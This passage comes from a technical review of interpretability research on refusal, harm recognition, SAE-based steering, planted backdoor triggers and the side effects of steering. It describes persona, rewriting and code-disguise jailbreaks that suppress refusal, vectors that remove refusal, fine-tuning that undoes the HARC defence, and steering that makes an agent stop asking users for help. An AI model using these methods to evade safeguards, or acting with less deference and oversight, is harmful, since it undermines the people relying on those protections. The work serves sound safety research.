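Whether Llama will refuse may already be settled at those layers. Reblitz-Richardson found that replacing the activations for a harmful request with those for its harmless counterpart consistently lowered Llama's refusal signal at layers below 15 but not at layer 16. A late edit to the harm signal may therefore have little effect on whether Llama refuses, although a late edit can still stop a refusal from appearing in the reply.

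Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, made such an edit by adding a vector for a compliant persona at layer 20. On 313 harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. The vector only partly opposes the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Of Llama's steered replies, 42.2% were harmful and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic.

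Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal after the model has computed it. They consider their strongest evidence to be that projecting out the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%. However, they had added the vector at that same layer. If v is the unit persona direction and α the amount added, the result is

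(h + αv) − (v·(h + αv))v = h − (v·h)v

The added amount α cancels, so this run is equivalent to ablating the persona direction in an unsteered model. We would expect such a model to refuse, so the result is uninformative. Projecting the direction out at layer 18 had almost no effect, but this is also uninformative because the researchers hadn't yet added the vector at that point.

Projecting out the persona direction restored refusal to 85.9% at layer 22 and 49.8% at layer 24, while projecting out a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6%. Much of the persona's effect therefore still lies along that persona direction two layers after the edit, but less of it does four layers after.

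Zhong and Li didn't test whether the steered model still recognised harm. They built their vector by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive, including "Treat every question as potentially dangerous." Adding the vector might therefore make requests seem less dangerous to the model as well as making it more compliant. Asking the steered model which requests could cause harm would help to distinguish these effects.

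### Harm that the model registers but doesn't refuse

In the support example, the developer wants the model to recognise the trigger without producing the response. When the trigger is a harmful request and the response is refusal, this is usually a safety failure, because the model can recognise the harm and still help.

Besides the persona prompts, which suppress only the refusal direction, Chua and colleagues examined two other broad kinds of attack on Llama. Rewriting the request in more innocent terms suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The model complied in all three cases, so an active refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

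The researchers then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's replies and computed new directions by comparing harmful, harmless and refusing replies. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, the replies strongly activated the harmfulness direction, even when the rewritten request had not. The refusal signal also rose, but too late to stop the reply. Replies to the disguised requests activated the harmfulness direction less strongly, but still more than harmless replies did.

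This signal may reflect dangerous subject matter rather than recognition of wrongdoing, because the direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text. The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions is also less consistent across models in replies. Between layers 12 and 27, the cosine between the two directions falls from 0.45 to 0.27 in Llama but rises from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen.

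A similar gap between recognising harm and refusing appears in longer conversations. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that harm became easier to read from the activations of three models as attacks progressed over several turns, but the harmfulness directions remained only weakly aligned with directions related to refusal. These are correlations, so they don't show why the attacks succeeded.

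Like a count of apologies, a low refusal rate doesn't show whether the model still recognises harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the developer needs more or better safety data if recognition has failed, but needs to fix how the model uses recognition if it is intact.

Where recognition survives, a developer can also detect it from the model's activations. Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, checks whether a request's activation at its last token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On harmful requests that used persuasion against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe content. The two were roughly comparable across different kinds of attack. Latent Guard can also flag when the model refuses a request it represents as harmless.

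Latent Guard still detected harmful requests after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept them, so training away refusal left the harm signal readable. A readable signal is enough for Latent Guard, because it can block a reply even if the model's later layers don't use the signal. But it would probably miss attacks that suppress the signal at the end of the request, as rewriting the request did in Llama.

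### Training refusal to follow recognition

Chua and colleagues' HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains the model so that recognising harm more reliably leads to refusal. It first measures how closely the activation at the end of the request aligns with the harmfulness direction, and how closely the activation at the end of the template aligns with the refusal direction. These cosines are p_harm and p_ref. On a harmful prompt, the training loss is

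L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the smallest alignment that avoids a penalty. Suppose m is 0.5 and a persona prompt gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The harm signal is already strong enough, so the whole loss of 0.4 comes from the refusal signal, and training strengthens it. On a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive alignment with either direction:

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

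The training examples couple the two signals, because every harmful prompt trains both to be active and every harmless prompt trains both to be inactive. No term in either formula depends on both cosines. HARC applies the same loss to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that harm the model detects late can still lead to refusal. A third term trains the model to write explicit refusals to harmful prompts, and a fourth keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

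HARC trains the layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most from each other but each stays similar from prompt to reply. In Llama, these are layers 25 to 28. In layers where the two directions nearly coincide, such as layer 12, activations along them already rise and fall together, so training could add little coupling. Because training changes the directions, HARC recomputes them every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old.

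| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of four kinds | 43.0%, 9.2% | 63.2%, 13.3% |
| Refusals on XSTest, a test of false refusals | 10.9%, 3.5% | 9.1%, 2.6% |
| Average score on five ability tests | 0.668, 0.670 | 0.714, 0.717 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced successful attacks on Llama to 15.7% but raised false refusals to 23.9%. That version lacked both the coupling loss and the term that protects behaviour on harmless prompts, so this comparison doesn't show which of them kept false refusals low.

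HARC was much less effective against requests disguised as code, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The researchers explain that the method strengthens an existing harm signal, and these requests produce almost none. Someone with access to the weights can also undo HARC with only about 160 harmful examples.

HARC's training makes the harmfulness and refusal directions more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. Ablating refusal there should remove more of the harm signal than before, although the researchers didn't test this. HARC may also make ablation less necessary, because a model that refuses only when it detects harm has fewer false refusals to remove. The same approach wouldn't help the support assistant, because grovelling is the wrong response even when the customer is angry.

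### One kind of harm or several

A single harmfulness direction may not cover every kind of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Husieva and Alvarez found low to moderate cosine similarities between harmfulness directions from different kinds of attack, and that a direction from one kind usually detected another less well.

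*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds variety in refusal, with distinct directions for 11 categories. Some of these categories cover requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities, so the categories differ in more than the kind of harm. Still, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's SAE analysis suggests that the categories share a core set of refusal features, while other features affect the style of each refusal. This core would explain why one direction can change so many kinds of refusal.

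Differences between kinds of harm make recognition harder to test. Suppose that five categories have unit harmfulness directions and that every pair has a cosine of 0.3. The cosine between their average direction and any one of them is

√((1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5) = 0.66

A sixth category with a cosine of 0.3 to each of the five would have a cosine of only 0.3 / 0.66, or 0.45, with their average. A probe along the average direction would pick up a weaker signal from the new category, so a low reading might reflect a poor fit even if the model has recognised the harm. A steering edit might likewise preserve the average harm signal but remove much of the signal for one category, so a developer would need to test recognition separately for each category that matters, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm.

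When different categories of request share a refusal signal, a developer who ablates it to stop false refusals of medical questions may also stop justified refusals of requests for help with fraud, even if the model still recognises the fraud.

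## Features that fire on a situation and features that change the output

A developer who finds a whole refusal direction too broad might edit SAE features instead, because each is supposed to represent one concept. The usual method is to label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, then steer with the feature whose label fits. But a feature that fires on apologies often doesn't make the model produce them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a response without affecting recognition, but it also makes the right feature harder to find.

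### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what a feature responds to separately from what it produces, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both measures start from a list, L, of the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. To find these tokens, they treat the direction that the feature writes as if it were a final activation, convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 highest.

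For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and pick out the most strongly activating token in each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then find the token in L that the model now ranks highest. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they compute

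P = (1 − r/V) p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it.

One feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.822, so about 82% of its top tokens are forms of that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate steering with this feature did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong steering made it repeat "school" over and over. A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Its list contains only forms of "hair". The rank factor is almost 1 for a top-ranked token, so the output score means that one of these forms reached a probability of about 81%. With steering at a suitable strength, the model wrote fluently about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

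The repeated "school" shows that the first feature affects the output. The model continued as if the previous word were "primary", so the feature seems to represent the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. This is close to recognition as defined here, because later computation uses the information.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at every layer. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that usually appear with the feature's word instead of that word itself. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

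These scores don't show that features linking a trigger to a response are rare, because the input score is high only if a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes. A feature in the support assistant that fires on "stupid" and promotes "sorry" would have an input score of zero and could have a high output score. It would then count as a pure output feature, even though it both responds to the customer's anger and promotes the apology. A developer therefore also needs to check which messages activate a feature before treating it as safe to remove.

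### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. For detection, a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that gets a 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

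The difference of means is among the best methods for detection but steers poorly. SAE features do badly at both. Prompting steers best, followed by fine-tuning. The table gives steering scores for Gemma 2 9B, including a later run by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
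| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, later run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, later run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The difference of means scored only 51% as high as ReFT-r1 on steering at layer 20 and 39% as high at layer 31, so a good detector can be a weak steering vector. But ReFT-r1 is competitive at both detection and steering, so the same direction can sometimes do both. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness showed that the difference of means isn't always the better detector.

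Arad and colleagues describe their improvement as two- to threefold. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 gave SAE scores 2.9 times the original benchmark result at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31. Their own run without the filter also scored higher than the original, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Compared with that run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. Dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average, so the filtered score covers fewer concepts than the other methods' scores.

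A separate test measured how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in steered text. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average count from 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no real difference. This comparison is cleaner but partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes those same tokens.

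Bad labels may explain some of the poor steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature matches a tag well if it fires often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. With these labels, an output-score filter and a separately chosen strength for each feature, SAE steering came close to LoRA on the benchmark but remained below prompting. Even features chosen only by how well they matched the tags were surprisingly good at producing the labelled topic. Features that detect a topic may therefore also steer the model toward it more often than the original benchmark suggests, at least for topics like baseball.

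### Past and future behaviour

For a response such as grovelling, "detection" can also mean noticing that the model has already grovelled. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested whether features that detect past behaviour also predict what a model is about to do. They studied six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer.

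The researchers cut each response after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times to estimate how likely the behaviour was from that point. Small differences in wording could change the estimate. In one example, the model complied in about 70% of continuations when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". They then trained one linear probe on activations from all the sentences to predict these probabilities, and another only on activations from the final answers, where the behaviour had already happened.

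The prediction probe identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. The detection probe was clearly worse during the reasoning, although the gap narrowed towards the end and disappeared in the final answer. Part of the gap may exist because the detection probe wasn't trained on activations from the reasoning. Still, most steering vectors also come from finished replies, so they may have the same weakness.

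The researchers steered the model by having it write several candidates for each sentence and keeping the one whose activations predicted the most or the least of the behaviour. One test used Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. With this method, the rate of siding with the poster fell from 69.7% to 13.8% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but only from 58.5% to 43.2% in gpt-oss-20b.

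Sentence selection and activation steering had similar effects in the DeepSeek model, but activation steering made the text less natural in 9 of 12 cases, while sentence selection did so in only one. In gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours and broke the output for the other three. In the largest model, QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger.

The experiment shows that a response can be predictable before it appears in the text. For the support assistant, a probe trained on finished apologies could miss the point at which the model starts heading towards one. The results don't show that adding a prediction direction would steer better than adding a detection direction, because sentence selection doesn't edit activations. The probes that chose the sentences were also nonlinear, so they had no single direction to add.

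### The most discriminative direction

Dang and Ngo tested how well directions detect harmful requests and how well ablating them stops refusals. The direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests came from linear discriminant analysis, which, like the filters from brain imaging, accounts for how the activations vary. Its AUROC in Gemma 2 9B was 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the difference of means. The table shows how often three models gave a harmful answer to a harmful request after ablation at the last layer.

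| Direction ablated | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Random | 12.5% | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| Most discriminative | 23.8% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Difference of means | 51.2% | 32.1% | 15.4% |
| Difference of means, centred | 50.8% | 63.3% | 13.3% |

The most discriminative direction had little more effect than a random one in Gemma, and in every model it had less effect than the difference of means, with or without centring. Centring removes the part of the direction that overlaps with the average activation on harmless prompts. It had a large effect in Llama, and in Gemma it cut the share of replies that degenerated into repetition from 50% to 1%.

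At the last layer, the mathematics explains how a good detector can be a poor target. All that remains is to rescale the activation h and convert it into a score for each token. If ℓ(h) is the list of scores before the edit, then ablating a unit direction u gives scores proportional to

ℓ(h) − √d · cos(h, u) · f

where d is the number of dimensions and f is the list of scores that u itself contributes to the tokens. The cosine determines how strongly the edit acts on a particular message, while f determines which words it makes more or less likely. A detector only needs the cosine to differ between harmful and harmless requests. A direction that stops refusals must also have an f that covers words such as "Sorry" and "cannot", and the most discriminative direction mainly affected words unrelated to refusal.

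This formula doesn't apply at earlier layers, because later layers can transform the edit. A last-layer edit also can't show whether the model still recognises harm while it produces the next token, because no layers remain to use that recognition.

The same method worked much less well on emotions. Dang and Ngo built directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid from short stories, then ablated them while the models wrote new stories. Ablating the centred direction would change the next token on 70% to 97% of harmful requests for refusal, but at only 5% to 15% of positions in stories with the target emotion for emotions. The anger direction mostly affected the punctuation that closes shouted dialogue, and ablating it moved the anger into the narration. An apology at the start of a reply may resemble refusal, since it depends on a few words, but a grovelling tone that lasts several paragraphs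 is probably more like an emotion.

### Planted triggers

We can't be sure which part of an angry customer's message sets off a model's response, whereas a planted trigger is known in advance. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English and French models trained with two harmless triggers. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

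The researchers trained SAEs on the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters and searched for features that fire at the end of a trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. The translation requests help exclude features that only represent French or German. They scored detection by F1, which is 1 when a feature fires on every trigger and nothing else. To test whether features change the output, they ablated the selected features on prompts with the trigger and added single features on prompts without it.

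Earlier work traced how the 8B model processes the French trigger. Attention heads in the early layers collect information about the trigger phrase's words at its last token. The middle layers then carry this signal along directions that ordinary language probes don't detect, and the last layer converts it into French words.

At layer 15, in the middle of this path, Antoun and colleagues found perfect detectors in the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network, and in the residual stream. Only features in the residual stream gave much control. In the best runs, ablating them reduced French continuations from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to 0%. One attention SAE had a perfect French detector, but ablation removed none of the French, and adding a feature produced French only 1% of the time.

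The early layers have already written the trigger signal into the residual stream by layer 15, so removing it from one later attention output leaves the earlier copy in place. A failed ablation therefore shows only that the model doesn't need the copy in that attention output, and the model may still use it.

Features at the final layer, by contrast, seem to reflect the model's choice of French without causing it. The best French detector there fired on 95% of the triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and it promoted common French words. Ablating the selected features at this layer didn't reduce the French. The rate of French responses was 71% before and 77% after.

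The results also depended on the SAEs' training text. About 0.02% of the examples in the ordinary mix contained a trigger, so the researchers also trained SAEs on an enriched mix with about 1%. With the enriched mix, the trigger was readable in the early and middle layers of the 1B model but less so in later ones. Ablation reduced the rate of French continuations by at least 80 percentage points at layers 2 to 8. For German, the largest reduction was 68 points, at layer 11. No feature in the 1B model detected both triggers well, while the 8B model had such features in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible. The 8B model may therefore detect the presence of a trigger partly separately from the language it calls for.

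Removing a response and inducing it were quite different tests. The table gives the best results from several groups of SAEs, so the two numbers in a row can come from different SAEs. The 1B rows come from SAEs trained on the ordinary mix, and the 8B rows come from SAEs trained on the enriched mix.

| Model and layer | Language | Continuations removed by ablation | Continuations induced by adding a feature |
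|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 8 | French | 5 points | 98% |
| 1B, layer 12 | German | 86 points | 4% |
| 8B, layer 15 | French | 79 points | 89% |
| 8B, layer 15 | German | 92 points | 1% or less |

Features chosen by output score may not be the right ones to ablate, because the score measures what happens when a feature is added. At layer 8 of the smaller model, adding a feature from an SAE trained on the ordinary mix produced French almost every time, but ablation lowered the rate of French by at most 5 points when the real trigger was present. With SAEs trained on the enriched mix, ablation at the same layer lowered the rate by at least 80 points, but adding a feature produced French at most 4% of the time. A developer who wants to stop an assistant from grovelling should therefore test ablation on angry messages, and not rely on finding a feature that makes the assistant grovel.

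Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was hard to induce because it made up less than 1% of the models' training text. But they also trained some SAEs on text with every trigger removed, and one feature from such an SAE made the 8B model continue in German 93% of the time. The difficulty may therefore lie in which features the other SAEs learned or which ones the researchers selected.

Passing the activations through the same SAE, without ablating anything, unexpectedly reduced German continuations on triggered prompts to 0%. The SAE had apparently learned a way to produce German but no way to represent the trigger, so its reconstruction lost the trigger's signal. This removes recognition and leaves the ability to respond, which is the reverse of what the support developer wants.

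The main experiments don't test whether the trigger was still readable after ablation stopped the language switch. There is reason to doubt that it was, at least near the edit, because the researchers chose features to ablate because they detect the trigger. Unlike Bohacek and colleagues, they also replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back what the SAE failed to capture. The experiment therefore resembles deliberately erasing recognition, and it shows that the switch depends on the trigger signal at that point.

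Researchers could test readability by training a new probe several layers after the edit to distinguish the two triggers from each other and from ordinary text, then checking whether the model can still copy the phrase. Copying alone would be weak evidence, because attention can retrieve the words from earlier layers without the model recognising them as a trigger. Even a good result might not apply to anger, which has no fixed wording.

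### Whether SAEs create the split

An SAE's training doesn't require it to divide concepts the way the model does. A concept may be split across several narrow features, each of which detects it well but has only part of its effect on the output. A narrow feature can also absorb a general one, so that the general feature doesn't fire in some cases where it should.

Suppose a furious customer demands a refund, and the activation is 4a + 3b, where a represents anger and b the demand. The SAE could use separate features for a and b. But if it has learned a feature for angry refund demands that writes 0.8a + 0.6b, it can reconstruct the activation more sparsely with that feature alone, at strength 5. The anger feature is then zero even though the activation contains four units of anger, and ablating the feature changes nothing. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model hasn't recognised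 the anger or doesn't use it.

Splitting happens in practice. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda decomposed a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write about weddings. On the word "weddings" alone, they found two features for weddings, another for plurals and another for the end of the word. When they kept only the features that looked relevant, the resulting vector steered much worse than the original.

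Splitting is less likely to explain the backdoor results, because Antoun and colleagues ablated all the selected features together. They also repeated the experiments with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries partly to reduce absorption. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these SAEs detected the French trigger perfectly too, but ablating their features reduced French continuations by only 6 percentage points, compared with 79 for the standard SAEs. Adding their features induced French just 2% of the time. The gap between detection and control therefore remained with Matryoshka SAEs, and for French it grew. For German, ablation worked about equally well with both designs. The type of SAE affects which features appear to control a response, even in the same model and layer.

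Experiments without SAEs provide the best evidence that SAEs don't create the whole gap. Dang and Ngo found the gap using directions computed directly from activations, and Kortukov and colleagues found that detection probes predict future behaviour poorly. The claim that individual features are nearly always either input features or output features has weaker support because it rests on one family of models, one set of SAEs and scores based on single tokens.

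Some features also both fire on a situation and change the output. Conmy and Nanda found that the feature most active on the word "Anger" made GPT-2 XL write angrily and damaged its other predictions less than the full vector it came from. Bohacek and colleagues had a model rewrite replies at seven levels, from strongly opposed to sycophancy to strongly sycophantic, and kept the features whose average activation rose steadily with either sycophancy or opposition to it. These features could be used both to detect sycophancy and to reduce it. But they detected it in the reply, so this doesn't show that one feature both detects what the user wants and produces the flattery.

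A developer also can't judge what a steering vector will affect by looking up its name among the SAE's feature labels. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features and found the feature labelled with the same concept among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Either the vectors change behaviour without representing the concept, or the SAE represents the concept through features with other labels.

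Steering with a feature, even a correctly labelled one, also shifts any features that write in similar directions. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours generally needed less steering strength to raise the refusal rate by ten points. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the relationship to neighbours related to the same behaviour adding to the steering effect.

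Subtracting an apology feature could also weaken its neighbours, which may include features for the customer's anger. Khan and colleagues only added features and left unintended effects for later work, so they didn't measure how often this happens.

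## Side effects and lost abilities

Subtracting an apology feature could weaken features for the customer's anger, and could also change unrelated behaviour, such as how much detail the assistant gives. Ong and colleagues measured such side effects on an unusually large scale. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour at a time, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent.

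### The cross-effect matrix

The behaviours come from seven kinds of work, including coding, tutoring and customer support. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction as the difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a direction only if steering along it changed that behaviour's score in the intended way, which left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

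They steered along each direction at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, and generated four replies per strength to each of 96 prompts. For every prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the steering towards behaviour i grew stronger. The average slope over the prompts, M_ij, is one entry in a cross-effect matrix. Multiplying it by the width w_i of the range of strengths gives the total change in the score, on a scale from 1 to 4:

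Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) from steering towards clear explanations of policy.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model. It ranged from terse replies to replies with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. An edit that happens to make the support assistant terser could therefore reduce both its apologies and its sympathy, even if the model recognises the anger as well as before. Reply length alone explained at most 19% of the variation, so the pattern also involves what the replies contain. Removing the pattern left about half of the significant effects much the same.

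Steering one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering the second affects the first. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. It explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours held out of the fit, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction was no better as a safety check, since its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02.

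Steering toward one behaviour can strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakens the first. This can happen when the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction that detects it. Suppose that adding (1, 0) produces thoroughness and adding (0, 1) produces disclosure. Later components read thoroughness along (1, −1) and disclosure along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) then raises both readings by one, while adding (0, 1) raises disclosure by one and lowers thoroughness by one. Each steering direction affects the other behaviour as strongly as its own, even though the two directions are at right angles.

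### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering. They trained a linear map W to predict the activations four or five layers above the edit from the activations at the edited layer. For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe r_j to predict the judge's score from the later activations. Both used only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, whereas measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 steered ones. The forecast is

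M̂_ij = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

W maps the steering vector v_i to the later layer, and the dot product measures how much the result resembles behaviour j. A positive value predicts that behaviour j will increase. Unlike cosine similarity, the formula can give opposite signs for the two effects in a pair. It also works when nobody has managed to steer behaviour j, because it needs only a probe for that behaviour.

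The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects when the steered behaviour is new to the method.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
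| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Among the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was within statistical error. The method's top tenth also included only about a fifth of the actual largest effects. A simple list of the behaviours that steering usually disturbs most identified more of them. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but a forecast of no effect on empathy would be only weak evidence that steering leaves empathy intact.

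Most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers ran the steering and gave the probes the real change in activations, the correlations were still only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. Refitting the probes to the measured effects of steering other behaviours raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text can therefore be inaccurate on a steered model. If an anger probe's reading falls after an edit, the model may still handle angry customers as before.

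### Empathy, handovers and harmful intent

Several of the 67 behaviours depend on recognising a trigger. Empathy means acknowledging the emotional content of a message, and de-escalation means calming an upset user. Escalation judgement means recognising when a human should take over. Harmful-intent detection means inferring that a request may have a harmful purpose and responding to that purpose.

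The judge sees only the reply, so these scores measure recognition indirectly, through responses that rely on it. Lost recognition would be a plausible explanation if an edit lowered empathy, de-escalation and escalation judgement together, but a drop in empathy alone might mean that the assistant had become brisker.

Two of these scores also did well in a check against human ratings. One author rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation with the judge was 1.00 for harmful-intent detection and 0.99 for empathy. Only four of the 15 behaviours reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70. The check is weaker than one using ratings written entirely by a person, because a language model drafted the ratings and the author corrected them.

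The paper shows the effects on these behaviours as coloured cells and prints numbers only for the nine strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B. None of those nine involves harmful-intent detection, empathy, de-escalation or escalation judgement, and six involve initiative or the use of examples. This suggests that the largest side effects are on how much the model elaborates, but moderate losses in other behaviours are still possible.

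In the Gemma models, harmful-intent detection was among the behaviours that least followed the pattern from terse to elaborate, at about the 15th percentile. In Qwen, refusal and the withholding of dangerous details followed it closely, so making Qwen terser or more talkative is more likely to change how it handles risky requests than doing the same to Gemma. Steering Gemma-3-4B along the direction for harmful-intent detection changed only nine other behaviours, compared with 36 for initiative. Steering effects are often asymmetric, so a developer can't infer from this whether steering another behaviour would damage harmful-intent detection.

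The researchers released the full matrices, so anyone can look up the missing numbers. But each entry averages over six sets of 16 prompts, and only one set concerns emotional support. If steering lowered empathy by one point on those 16 prompts and changed nothing elsewhere, the entry would fall by only 0.17 points, which is smaller than the median side effect. Looking at the support prompts alone would avoid this averaging, but 16 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate. In Gemma-3-4B, the differences between prompt sets had a correlation of only 0.28 across two halves of the data.

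The list of behaviours also lacks grovelling and flattery. The closest item is resistance to a false premise, which doesn't cover an assistant that abandons a correct diagnosis because the customer shouts. The researchers steered every token, including those in the user's message, so a fall in empathy wouldn't show whether steering had damaged the model's reading of the message or only its reply.

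### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

A developer might try to avoid side effects by choosing steering vectors at right angles to each other. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested five nearly orthogonal vectors in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, running as an agent that could search the web, run code, edit files or ask the user for help. The vectors were for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference, and the largest cosine between any two was 0.086. Yap made each vector by training a probe on SAE features and adding up the features' decoder directions, weighted by the probe.

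All five vectors, even the one for deference, made the model less likely to ask the user for help. Over 50 scenarios, the autonomy vector cut requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The persistence and risk vectors changed the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but their own measures by only 0.52 and 0.40.

Orthogonal vectors can share an effect because a later component may read a direction that overlaps with all of them. For example, five unit vectors at right angles to one another can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that direction. Adding one unit of any of them then raises the component's reading by about 0.45.

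The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Nine of the ten pairs of vectors come from different layers, and Yap warns that cosines between layers are hard to interpret. Only the vectors for tools and risk come from the same layer, with a cosine of −0.065. The measure of autonomy also counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks the user, even when it does nothing. In the reported result for the risk vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering, so some of its apparent autonomy was probably inactivity.

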